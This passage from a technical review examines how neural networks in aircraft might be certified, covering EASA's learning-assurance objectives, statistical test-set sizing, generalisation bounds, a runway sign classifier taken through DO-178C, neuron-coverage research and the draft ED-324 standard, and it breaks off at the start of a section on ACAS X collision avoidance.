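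The other three headings are easier to review. For accuracy, Daedalean looked for systematic errors and collected its data from the same image source that would be used in operation, which avoids errors caused by a change of camera. For traceability, it recorded every step from the raw image to the training example so that others could repeat the process. For independence, EASA requires that a safety-related test set share no data point with the other two sets.

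All this work concerns the data the network learned from and how people will test the network. The XOR run that stopped early showed that training on faultless data can still produce the wrong function. The review of the test set matters most, because nearly all the later evidence about the network's behaviour relies on that set.

### Reviewing the choices made before training

LM-01 requires a description of the network's architecture. The landing system uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small groups of weights at every position in the image. A reviewer can infer from this that the early layers will respond to a painted edge in much the same way wherever it appears. The architecture also determines the form of the output, so a network that returns runway geometry cannot issue a command to the controls. Within these limits, the network can still compute an enormous number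 of functions, including many that put the runway corners in the wrong place.

LM-02 is the closest EASA comes to a conventional design review. Before training, developers must justify the model family, learning algorithm, activation and loss functions, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step), and method for setting the initial weights. They must also set acceptable levels for bias, variance, stability and robustness, and state the performance they expect on each of the three data sets.

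The loss function is one choice a reviewer can usefully challenge. Suppose network A places a corner one pixel off in every image, while network B is exact in 999 images out of 1,000 and 500 pixels off in the last. If the loss is the average error, it is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so training would favour B. If the loss is the average squared error, it is 1 for A and 250 for B, so training would favour A. In an image 512 pixels wide, a 500-pixel error could put the runway on the wrong side. LM-02 requires developers to explain how the loss relates to the performance measures, and a reviewer can do this calculation before anyone trains a network.

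However, a well-chosen loss only makes the preferred function more likely, because training may not reach it. The acceptable levels in LM-02, by contrast, constrain the function once someone measures the trained network against them, so their usefulness depends on that measurement.

### What the remaining learning objectives establish

The table follows the later objectives through the landing example. LM-04, on generalisation, needs separate treatment.

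| Objective | In the landing system | What it establishes about the function |
|---|---|---|
| LM-03: qualify the training environment as far as the assurance relies on it | TensorFlow, a common software library, on a cluster of graphics processors; the assurance relies on them very little | Nothing |
| LM-05: document the training results | Training curves and scores on the training and validation sets | Nothing directly, but a curve can expose a run that stopped too early |
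| LM-06: assess changes such as removing weights or storing them less precisely | No such changes at this stage | How much the changes altered the function |
| LM-07 and LM-08: balance bias and variance, and show that training is reproducible | Repeated training on varied data, to show that scores stay similar | That the recipe gives similar average results |
| LM-09: measure the final network on the test set | Results in a summary document | A limit on its average error |
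| LM-10: test the network against its requirements | Conditions on the distribution of errors over sequences of frames | A limit on specific kinds of error |
| LM-11: analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Inspection of the training run for overfitting and large oscillations | Nothing beyond the recipe |
| LM-12 and LM-13: test stability under small disturbances and robustness in adverse conditions | Saliency maps and the sensitivity analysis | Behaviour around the inputs examined |
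| LM-14: check the generalisation bounds on the test set | Comparison of performance on familiar and unfamiliar runways | Whether average performance carries over |
| LM-15: describe the resulting model | Tracked files with checksums | Which network the evidence belongs to |

In statistics, a model family has high bias if it is too simple to fit the task, and high variance if small changes in the training data change the result a great deal. Daedalean estimated both by retraining with bootstrapping, which draws a new training set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and with the jackknife, which leaves out a different part each time. For the selected model in LM-08, however, EASA defines variance as the spread of the model's errors on the training set. This is a different quantity, because a network could make nearly equal errors on all its training images and still have turned out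 quite differently if the developers had replaced some of them.

The evidence for LM-11 is also narrower than the objective. EASA names random initialisation as a possible source of instability, but the example only describes the course of training. Similar average scores would not be enough to show stability either, because retrained networks can behave very differently under changed conditions.

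Saliency maps give more direct evidence about the function itself. They highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, and could show that it relied on a building beside the runway. A reviewer can then ask for tests without the building. But each map explains only one image, so even many reassuring maps don't establish how the network will respond to a new one. EASA also considers formal methods promising for LM-13, but notes that current ones appear limited to the neighbourhood of particular inputs.

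EASA's rules for bought-in models divide the objectives in a similar way. When a developer buys a trained model that still needs conversion, LM-02 no longer applies, and the supplier's documents can count towards LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11. The buyer must carry out LM-09, LM-10 and LM-12 to LM-15. EASA accepts the supplier's documents for most of the learning process but requires new tests of the network. RU-03 adds that the buyer should identify and deactivate functions of the model that it does not use. This is reasonable for a program with separate modules, but hard to do when the same weights contribute to many functions.

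### How many test images are enough

Suppose the testers count an image as an error when any predicted corner is more than a certain distance from its true position. The true error rate is the chance of an error on an image drawn at random from operation. The testers measure the error rate on n test images and want to know how far it could be from the true rate.

Hoeffding's inequality answers this. If the images are independent draws from operation, the chance that the two rates differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this chance equal to a tolerance δ and solving for n gives

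n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misled (δ = 0.001) require about 38,000 images (ln(2,000) ≈ 7.6, divided by 0.0002). If the network errs on 0.5% of them, the testers can conclude that its true error rate is below 1.5%.

The formula does not depend on the number of weights in the network, and the testers need not understand any of them. But the developers must have fixed the network before they saw the test results. If they test 100 candidates and pick the best, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 200 and the requirement rises to about 61,000 images. If they look at the failures and retrain to remove them, no simple correction exists. EASA warns in Issue 02 that such a repetition may require a new test set. Cima and colleagues correct a misleading passage on this point in the first study, explaining that comparing candidates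 is part of training and should not involve the test set.

Safety requirements usually concern much rarer failures, and for these Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful. A better approach is to count trials without a failure. If the failure rate were p, the chance of n independent successes would be (1 − p)ⁿ, so the testers need

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 with exactly one. In EASA's example, landing system failures can be as severe as the hazardous class, which aviation's scale limits to one in ten million per flight hour. Showing that the system meets this limit by testing alone would take about 30 million flight hours without a failure, which is more than 3,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft.

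Nobody tests conventional avionics software for that long either. DO-178C assigns the software no failure rate and relies largely on the design checks described earlier. Assurance of a neural network depends more on statistics, which are weakest for these rare failures. If a conventional monitor catches most of the network's errors, the network can be allowed to fail far more often than one time in ten million, but the developers must then show that the monitor works on the images where the network goes wrong.

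### Bounds from the size of the network

LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and EASA places it among the steps before training. A bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than ε", where the gap is the difference between the error in operation and the error on the training set.

The classical bounds go back to the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. They measure the flexibility of a model family by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points (not all in a row) in every way, but it cannot separate the two "yes" rows of the XOR table from the two "no" rows. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3. For n training examples, the version in Issue 02 is

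gap < √( (d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

For networks, d is typically at least as large as the number of weights. If d is one million, which is modest, and there are a million training images, the bound is about 0.83. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 0.83 on the gap rules out almost nothing. With ten million images, the bound falls to 0.55. To reach 0.01, the developers would need about 124 billion images, or roughly 130 years of video at 30 frames a second. With fewer images than d, the formula no longer applies.

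The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network in the family, including one that has memorised the training labels and is useless elsewhere. Training often finds much better networks, but the bound does not reflect this. EASA accepts in Issue 02 that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It mentions that compressing the network first can give tighter bounds. It also points to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set.

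A developer following Issue 02 would write down an expected bound under LM-04 before training and justify it mostly afterwards, under LM-09 and LM-14. Daedalean combined the two approaches, evaluating on test data and analysing complexity. Engineers could avoid the sampling problem if they had a complete specification and could check every input against it, but nobody has such a specification for runways in images.

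### Why camera images are rarely independent

The test-set formulas are valid only if the images are independent draws from the conditions of operation. At 30 frames a second, a two-minute approach yields 3,600 images, so eleven approaches would provide more than 38,000, but those images would not be independent. Consecutive frames show the same runway in the same light through the same lens, so if the network gets one wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too.

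Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each approach contributes m frames, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames from the same approach, then n frames are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 3,600 and a fairly low correlation of 0.1, the 38,000 frames are equivalent to about 105. The margin then grows from one percentage point to roughly 19. Reducing it to one point again would take about 3,800 approaches, and more if several of them used the same runway.

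EASA's independence rule prohibits common data points between the sets, but two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points. A team could put one in the training set and the other in the test set, satisfy the rule, and test the network on an image almost identical to one it was trained on. Daedalean therefore took a sensible precaution by considering runways and landings when it divided the data.

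Flight tests provide more realistic evidence but very few independent trials. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) describes a video of eight landings on one day in Florida, some on runways the network had seen in training and others on new ones. Even eight independent successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 31%, at 95% confidence, and these landings were not fully independent because they shared a day and a region. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* calls the system's performance robust on both kinds of runway, but this is a description from a press release, not a failure rate.

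The effect of a given per-frame error rate on a landing also depends on how correlated the errors are. A network that fails on 1% of frames will fail on about 36 of the 3,600 in an approach. If those frames are scattered, the conventional software can smooth out the errors. If all 36 come in a row while the sun reflects off a wet runway, the guidance may be wrong for more than a second. In the landing example, LM-10 handles this better than LM-09 because its conditions apply to errors over sequences of frames.

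The assumption of representative sampling is just as difficult. Developers collect images where they can fly, but customers will fly elsewhere, and airports repaint runways and add buildings after the test set is complete. Nobody has a list of all future approaches from which to draw a random sample. Developers can check the assumption in service, though this cannot prove in advance that the sample is representative. EASA's example includes recording inputs to see whether they still match the expected distribution, and comparing the system's outputs with satellite positioning and the radio landing system where available.

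### From the trained model to the aircraft

In the second V of the process, developers convert the trained model into an inference model by removing the parts needed only for training, translating the file into another format and adapting the arithmetic to the aircraft's computer. Under IMP-01 they set tolerances for differences between the two models' outputs. IMP-04 requires them to assess the effect of each transformation, and IMP-06 requires them to verify that the properties they care about still hold. These checks should catch errors like the clipping that turned XOR into OR.

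IMP-08 repeats the measurement on the test set with the inference model, and IMP-09 to IMP-11 repeat the tests of stability, robustness and requirements. These objectives constrain the function that will run on the aircraft. Cima and colleagues propose carrying out most of the verification at this stage. If the final version passes, it matters less whether the training software had a fault or the conversion tool was unreliable. This is a sound way to reduce dependence on unqualified tools, but it puts even more weight on the test set, because a fault that doesn't change the test results will go unnoticed.

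The landing example did not reach this stage. For lack of time, its flight tests used uncertified commercial hardware, including graphics processors. EASA says these processors need their own guidance, because their internal processes can interfere with one another in complex ways and their timing may vary from run to run. The 2024 edition of the second study added an appendix on the subject.

### The state of the rules

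Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, and limits it to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It also excludes networks that continue learning in service, so the aircraft flies with the same weights the reviewer examined.

Formal rulemaking began with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations of each aviation domain. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal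 among its recent work but not the second.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge), and advanced automation that a person may supervise remotely or not at all. The sampling problem would be harder in reinforcement learning, because the system's own actions affect which situations it encounters next.

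In the conference paper, EASA also says that MLEAP covers generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, and that these subjects are central to making assurance feasible.

The public record on products consists of plans and research. Daedalean (2022) intended to certify its camera-based system PilotEye first and add other sensors later. The two joint studies and the FAA project were research, and Cima and colleagues state that their report should create no expectation of future approval. The FAA was still sponsoring work on the problem in July 2026, when it published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), which concerns a system at the most demanding assurance level.

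## A runway sign classifier taken through existing avionics standards

While EASA was writing new objectives for neural networks, a small research group tried to apply existing avionics standards to one. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) works through DO-178C and its companion standards and concludes that a network could meet every objective at level D, the lowest level that has objectives. The group then built a demonstration system and later extended it to level C.

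The Runway Sign Classifier finds the signs beside runways and taxiways in pictures from a forward-facing camera. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes the first version. Its network, YOLOv2, is a compact and well-studied object detector. It takes an image 128 pixels square, draws a box around each sign, and labels the sign as mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words inside the box. The system is hypothetical, and the researchers tested the network on a PC rather than on aircraft hardware.

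The assurance level depends on the consequences of a failure, so the same network with the same weights could need a different level in each of three products. If the system only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure has minor effects and level D is enough. If it warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and brakes when they don't react, it needs level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, it needs level B or A.

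### Meeting level D

Dmitriev and his co-authors classified the trained network as low-level requirements, and the rest of their approach depended on that choice. In DO-178C, low-level requirements are those from which a programmer can write code directly. A trained network fits that description because it is a formula with all its numbers filled in. The classification follows an example in DO-331, the supplement for software that engineers develop from models. Training takes place earlier, at the system level, and the finished network then enters the software process.

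At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace them to high-level requirements, review them or measure how well the tests cover them. Classifying the learned weights as low-level requirements therefore means that nobody has to inspect the part of the design that people can't read. This is a fair reading of the standard, but it is acceptable only because a level D failure does little harm.

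The researchers listed eleven development and verification objectives. They excluded three (software architecture, producing and loading the code, and compatibility with the target computer) because a network raises no special difficulty there. They addressed the other eight with written requirements, peer review and tests. Because they treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements, reviewers checked the images for accuracy and consistency, as they would check text. The researchers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they tested.

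The images were 500 FlightGear flight simulator pictures of signs at four airports and about 50 real frames from taxiing videos on YouTube. The network's average precision exceeded 99% on the synthetic and real test images combined, above the required 95%.

That score is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had already used the test set to improve the network. When the network first did worse on the test images than on the validation images, they examined its failures, corrected faulty labels, added training images for the weak conditions and tested again until it reached the target. The test set was large enough for the requirement, since two errors in 200 fresh, independent images would show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. But the researchers' program had photographed each synthetic sign from several positions, and they shuffled the images at random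 before dividing them, so views of the same sign could end up in both the training set and the test set.

The researchers defined precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which most engineers call recall. This measure falls when the network misses a sign, but not when it reports a sign that isn't there. A separate robustness test included pictures of other objects with writing on them, so the researchers partly checked for false alarms.

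### Weights as a parameter data item

A file of weights resembles what DO-178C calls a parameter data item file, such as a configuration table or database, which changes what the software does without changing its executable code. In principle, a developer could verify the network's executable code once and then check each new weights file against its own requirements.

However, the standard requires the developer to verify "all behavior of the Executable Object Code resulting from the contents" of the file. This is easy for a single threshold, such as the 500 in the gear warning, because a tester can try heights just above and below it.

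If such a file held the two weights of the XOR network and each were required to lie between −3 and 3, the correct pair (1, −2) would pass, but so would (0, 1), which computes AND. The check misses this error because it tests each weight separately, and the function depends on their combination. An engineer could instead require that a equal 1 and b equal −2, but for a large network nobody knows the right values until training has produced them. The requirement would then be copied from the file, so checking the file against it could not reveal a wrong weight.

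Reviewers could treat the whole file as one item and judge it by how the software behaves when using it. But even if each weight could take only two values, 20 weights would allow more than a million different files, and each file determines an output for every possible image. Dmitriev and colleagues consider complete verification impossible for large networks, so they did not use the category.

### Two networks and a monitor at level C

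At level C, objectives for low-level requirements apply, so the classification that helped at level D makes compliance harder. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) present the extended system in *Runway Sign Classifier* and analyse 23 objectives that level C adds and that a network might affect. The table shows how they treated the main groups of objectives.

| Objective | What the researchers did |
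|---|---|
| Develop low-level requirements | Counted the trained networks as the design |
| Show that low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and comply with high-level requirements | Tested the networks on images instead of reading the requirements |
| Show that low-level requirements conform to the project's standards | Peer-reviewed the network models |
| Identify derived low-level requirements | Could not do so; relied on the system architecture |
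| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Could not do so; relied on the system architecture |
| Show that tests cover the low-level requirements | Found no relevant measure; relied on the system architecture |
| Achieve statement coverage | Considered the measure unrepresentative; relied on the system architecture |
| Show that the executable code meets the low-level requirements and is robust | Tested the models only, not the code on its target computer |
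| Analyse how the software's parts exchange data and control | Left this to conventional methods, outside the study |

In their summary, they count 14 objectives as met directly, four as met at the level of the model and five as justified by the architecture, but their table gives the architectural justification for only four. By elimination, the fifth is the objective on the exchange of data and control, which they say conventional analysis could cover.

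*Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes an architecture with two different networks and a safety monitor. The architecture keeps YOLOv2 and adds Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them. One person built the YOLOv2 network in MATLAB and trained it on FlightGear images. Another built the Faster R-CNN network in Python and trained it on images from a different simulator, X-Plane. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the tests did not include it.

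Aviation has long allowed developers to assign redundant parts a lower assurance level than the whole system, if the parts fail independently. Here, each network needs only level D evidence, and the pair is supposed to justify level C. The two traceability objectives and the two coverage objectives therefore depend on the networks not making the same mistake.

If the two networks' errors are independent and each network is wrong on 1% of images, both will be wrong on one image in 10,000. If one in ten of the first network's errors also occurs in the second, both will be wrong on one image in 1,000. A safety assessment would need evidence of which figure is closer to the truth.

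The monitor accepts YOLOv2's answer if both networks report the same class and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area common to both boxes divided by the total area they cover. The researchers set the minimum IoU at 0.32 so that the system would remain available more than 95% of the time. This limit is lenient, since two boxes of the same size meet it even when one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width, which gives an IoU of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

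Availability is also the wrong basis for a safety argument, because it measures how often the monitor lets any answer through, while safety depends on how often it lets a wrong answer through. Box overlap does not measure how often both networks fail on the same image, although the researchers regard the distribution of overlap values as consistent with the networks' dissimilarity. Their reported standard deviation of 0.54, for a mean overlap of 0.66, is an error because it is too large for values between 0 and 1. The curve they fitted implies about 0.15.

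The monitor does little about missed signs. If one network finds a "do not enter" sign and the other does not, the system withholds the warning and marks its output as invalid. This is better than a confident wrong reading, because the crew can learn that the system isn't working. But if both networks miss the sign, their outputs match and the monitor has no disagreement to detect.

Some common causes of such failures remain even with different programmers and simulators. Both data sets had to meet the same written data requirements, which specify three airports and distances of 10 to 16 metres. But the researchers also carried over the original system requirement, which was to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. Through the same lens, a sign at 75 metres looks nearly five times smaller than one at 16. Two networks trained to the same narrow specification could easily share a weakness at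 long range, because a second network cannot make up for a requirement that left something out. The researchers had chosen the original numbers arbitrarily for a demonstration, so the mismatch is weak evidence about the quality of their engineering.

The reclassification, the second network and the monitor do not amount to an approval. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* reports that the level D objectives were all "satisfied or justified", but his summary of a talk on the same work says that no recognised means of compliance existed for machine learning systems, even at low criticality. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) is more sceptical. It analyses the current standards for systems, software and hardware and concludes that they do not apply directly, because data specify the behaviour and engineers can verify only a limited amount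 by inspecting the network. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Munich study met several objectives by reinterpreting them and acknowledges that the traceability objectives cannot be met in the ordinary sense.

### What a reviewer could trace instead

The researchers created a partial substitute for the missing trace. They attached tags such as "fog" or "dawn" to each image and wrote a tool that links the tags to the data requirements. Reviewers can then see how many images support each requirement and check a sample of them.

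The published counts show that this is useful. The counts for the four times of day add up to the full 552 images, but those for the four weather conditions add up to only 480, so 72 images seem to have no weather tag. A reviewer could find that gap without understanding the network. The distance problem is harder to find this way, because every image can match the data requirements even when those requirements don't match the system's purpose.

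Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed such traces. They argue that engineers use a neural network precisely when they cannot break a task into smaller requirements. They would therefore replace the low-level requirements with the inputs to training: the training data, the architecture and the "learning configuration", which includes the loss function, settings and random seeds.

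An added document, called a domain coverage model, links the pictures in the data set to the requirements. A requirement such as "recognise obstacles in an urban context" would apply to every picture in the set, so linking a picture directly to it would not explain why that particular picture is there. The domain coverage model divides "urban" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, and each picture links to one of these parts. If too many pictures link to the same part, the division is probably too coarse, and if too few do, it is probably too fine. Engineers may revise the domain coverage model after they have seen the data.

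de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, show such a chain in a hypothetical level D system that locates aircraft during aerial refuelling. The system must work under clear and cloudy skies. They refine this into four conditions (sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon) and require each to make up a quarter of the images in most of the data sets. A further requirement says that developers shall classify the lighting by the average brightness of the image.

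Every link in this chain is present, but the last one is doubtful. A morning image and an afternoon image can be equally bright, and average brightness also depends on whether the tanker is flying over sea or desert. A reviewer who checked only that the links existed would miss this, but reading them would probably reveal it, because people wrote them in ordinary language.

Choices of architecture and settings are harder to trace to requirements, since engineers mostly arrive at them by trial and error. In the first sign classifier, the loss function had four factors, and an automatic search set the first to 6 and the others to 1. No requirement specified the 6, so a developer can only record that this setting gave better results than the alternatives.

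Aravantinos and Diehl would use that record as the trace. Each new version of the network links to the previous one and to its score on a single agreed measure, so an assessor can check that every change improved the score. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. Requiring developers to start from a catalogue of simple networks and proceed in small steps could help prevent this, but it might rule out designs that improve only after several changes.

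Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, take a broader approach to record-keeping. They note that if training and operation are deterministic, the training code, initial weights, training data, operating code and input image together determine the network's output. Like Durand and colleagues, they want developers to record all of this. They add that the certification images should come from separate flights, ideally through an independent party. The records make it possible to investigate a failure by tracing how the network was produced. Evidence of how the network behaves comes from the certification test.

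The workshop reviewers of Aravantinos and Diehl's paper saw the same limit. Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with the paper after SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, rejected it in 2019. One reviewer praised the idea of linking versions to scores but objected that the data trace gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its requirements.

Tracing down to individual neurons would come closest to the original purpose. A computer can find the training examples that most influenced a given weight, as Cheng, Diehl and colleagues had suggested. Aravantinos and Diehl consider this irrelevant in practice, because a reviewer cannot work out what the weight does from a list of influential pictures. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest a more modest use of neurons that does not require interpreting them. Engineers record the range of each neuron's output on normal images, and the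 system raises an alarm in service when an output falls outside that range.

This would work on the network trained without the fourth row of the XOR table. The second neuron outputs 0 on all three training rows but outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which triggers the alarm. But in a large network, an unusual combination of neuron outputs could produce a wrong answer even when each output stays within its own range. The researchers say the method needs further evaluation.

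### Counting active neurons

Researchers have also looked for a replacement for structural coverage. In *DeepXplore* (2017), which Dmitriev and colleagues quote on the weakness of code coverage, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

For the XOR network's two hidden neurons and a threshold of 0, the results are as follows.

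| Test inputs | Outputs of first neuron | Outputs of second neuron | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The measure is most useful in the second line, where the inactive neuron shows that the tests are missing a case, the fourth row. Its weakness appears in the third line, where one test activates both neurons, but the network with a = b = 0 would pass that test, just as it passed the tests that gave full code coverage.

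If the threshold were 1, no test could activate the second neuron, because its output never exceeds 1. Doubling the numbers inside that neuron's bracket and halving b would raise its maximum output to 2 without changing the network's answers. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different coverage, unless the measuring tool corrects for scale.

In 2018, Sun, Huang and colleagues proposed stricter measures modelled on MC/DC. One applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the first neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron switches as a result. If "on" means an output above 0, the tests (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) cover both pairs in the XOR network. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) switches on the first hidden neuron and the output. Moving from (0, 1) to (1, 1) switches on the second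 hidden neuron and turns the output off.

This measure depends on the weights, unlike code coverage. In the AND network, the first hidden neuron has a weight of 0 and cannot affect the output, so the same three tests cover only one of the two pairs. Because no further test could cover the other pair, the network can never exceed 50% coverage, even though it is correct. Developers of conventional software face a similar problem with unreachable code, but they can read the code and explain why it is unreachable.

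The number of neuron pairs to test rises quickly with layer size. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs, and each pair needs two inputs between which one neuron switches and the other 999 in its layer do not. Ordinary photographs rarely differ in this way, so a program has to construct suitable inputs, usually by making small changes to existing ones.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

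The main criticism rests on this need to construct inputs. DeepXplore searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors. Such a search may succeed because it looks for disagreement, regardless of whether it increases coverage.

Li, Ma and colleagues made this argument in a short 2019 paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Coverage measures divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. The researchers found adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, throughout these regions, while natural inputs occupied few of them. They concluded that earlier studies had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they achieved high coverage.

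In 2020, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether neuron coverage is a good guide to test quality. They took existing methods of generating adversarial inputs and added a reward for activating more neurons. The resulting inputs revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some output classes over others.

In 2022, Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated an earlier study by Yan and colleagues and extended it with a larger network and higher-resolution images. They compared test generators that aim for coverage with generators that follow the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change an image to make the network's answer worse. The gradient methods were better at finding defects and at producing training examples that made the network more robust. However, training on those examples did not repair the defects that the coverage methods had found, so the two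 approaches were finding partly different problems.

Supporters of coverage have mostly responded by changing the measure. In 2023, Yuan, Pang and Wang accepted that existing neuron criteria correlated weakly with test set quality, and blamed this on treating each neuron separately. Their replacement describes the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, and they report that it correlates strongly with test diversity across images and text. Diversity is useful, but an assessor still has to show that it is relevant to the aircraft's operation.

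Another defence of neural network coverage measures starts from the purpose of coverage in DO-178C, which is to reveal code that the requirements-based tests never reached. Such code may point to a missing test or an unintended function. A measure could serve this purpose without predicting how many faults a test set finds, as the inactive neuron in the XOR example did. But an engineer can read unreached code and then write the missing test, remove the code or justify keeping it. If a neuron in a large network is inactive, the engineer usually cannot tell which test is missing. Deleting the neuron would not change any test result, but it might respond to a condition the tests left out, such as snow.

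The sign classifier studies reflect these doubts. In the level D study, the researchers listed neuron coverage among the options for higher levels, but said someone still had to establish its dependability and match it to the assurance levels. At level C, they reported that no relevant coverage measure existed for their networks and that EASA's guidance had no corresponding objective. Practice has moved towards covering operating conditions. In the 2025 refuelling example, de Cacqueray and colleagues plan separate test sets for generalisation, robustness and uncertainty.

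### The draft standard

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, for the parts of the process that existing standards cannot handle. Its unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent, defined as a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. A constituent can contain several items of software and hardware or form part of one item.

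In the sign classifier, a constituent might consist of YOLOv2 and the code that scales the camera image to 128 pixels. The text-recognition software and the monitor could remain under the conventional standards. This boundary lets system engineers assign requirements to the network as they would to any other part, without treating its weights as ordinary low-level requirements. According to de Cacqueray and colleagues, the draft first connects the constituent to the established system and safety processes, then covers the model's design and training, and finally its implementation.

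The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only if they do not continue learning in service. The highest level it covers is C, with equivalent limits for air traffic equipment on the ground. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is a higher level. It would cover the sign classifier that brakes the aircraft but not the one that taxis it.

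The committee justifies the ceiling as a way to guard against "novelty uncertainties" and introduce machine learning step by step. The statistics of testing also support it. Supporting level C's failure limit takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could accumulate those hours in one year, but they would need a century to support level B's limit.

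The ceiling may be less strict than it appears, because the committee applies it to the level of each item. As the sign classifier showed, designers can sometimes assign an item a lower level than the function it serves. Networks might then contribute to more critical functions if independent equipment protected against their failures. Assessors would again have to decide how independent that equipment was.

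The committee also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This differs from the yes-or-no correctness of the gear warning because the committee equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. A network can therefore count as correct even if it misreads some signs, as long as it does so no more often than the requirements allow.

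Publication of the standard has been delayed. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from 1 August to mid-September. At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, after a second ballot in March. Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote for a 2026 conference, described the standard as still in development. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for its worked examples, which the committee had planned for the second quarter of 2026, is now June 2027.

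## Collision avoidance networks: checking against a complete specification

Runways and signs have no complete specification, so most of the evidence about the networks that recognize them came from test images. For collision avoidance, however, engineers have a table that defines the intended output at each point on a fine grid of encounters, and they have trained neural networks to imitate it. A reviewer can compare such a network with its specification point by point, as with the four rows of the XOR table.

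### A table too large for the aircraft

Large passenger aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which warns the pilot when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close and advises a climb or descent. The US Federal Aviation Administration started work on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how ACAS X chooses its advisories. The developers estimated how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn in a given situation. An optimisation program then calculated a score for every possible advisory at every point on a grid of situations. The main aim was to avoid near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and a lesser aim was to avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily.

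In flight, the computer interpolates between the scores at the grid points around the current situation about once a second and issues the advisory with the best score. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advisories, and the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, adds horizontal ones.

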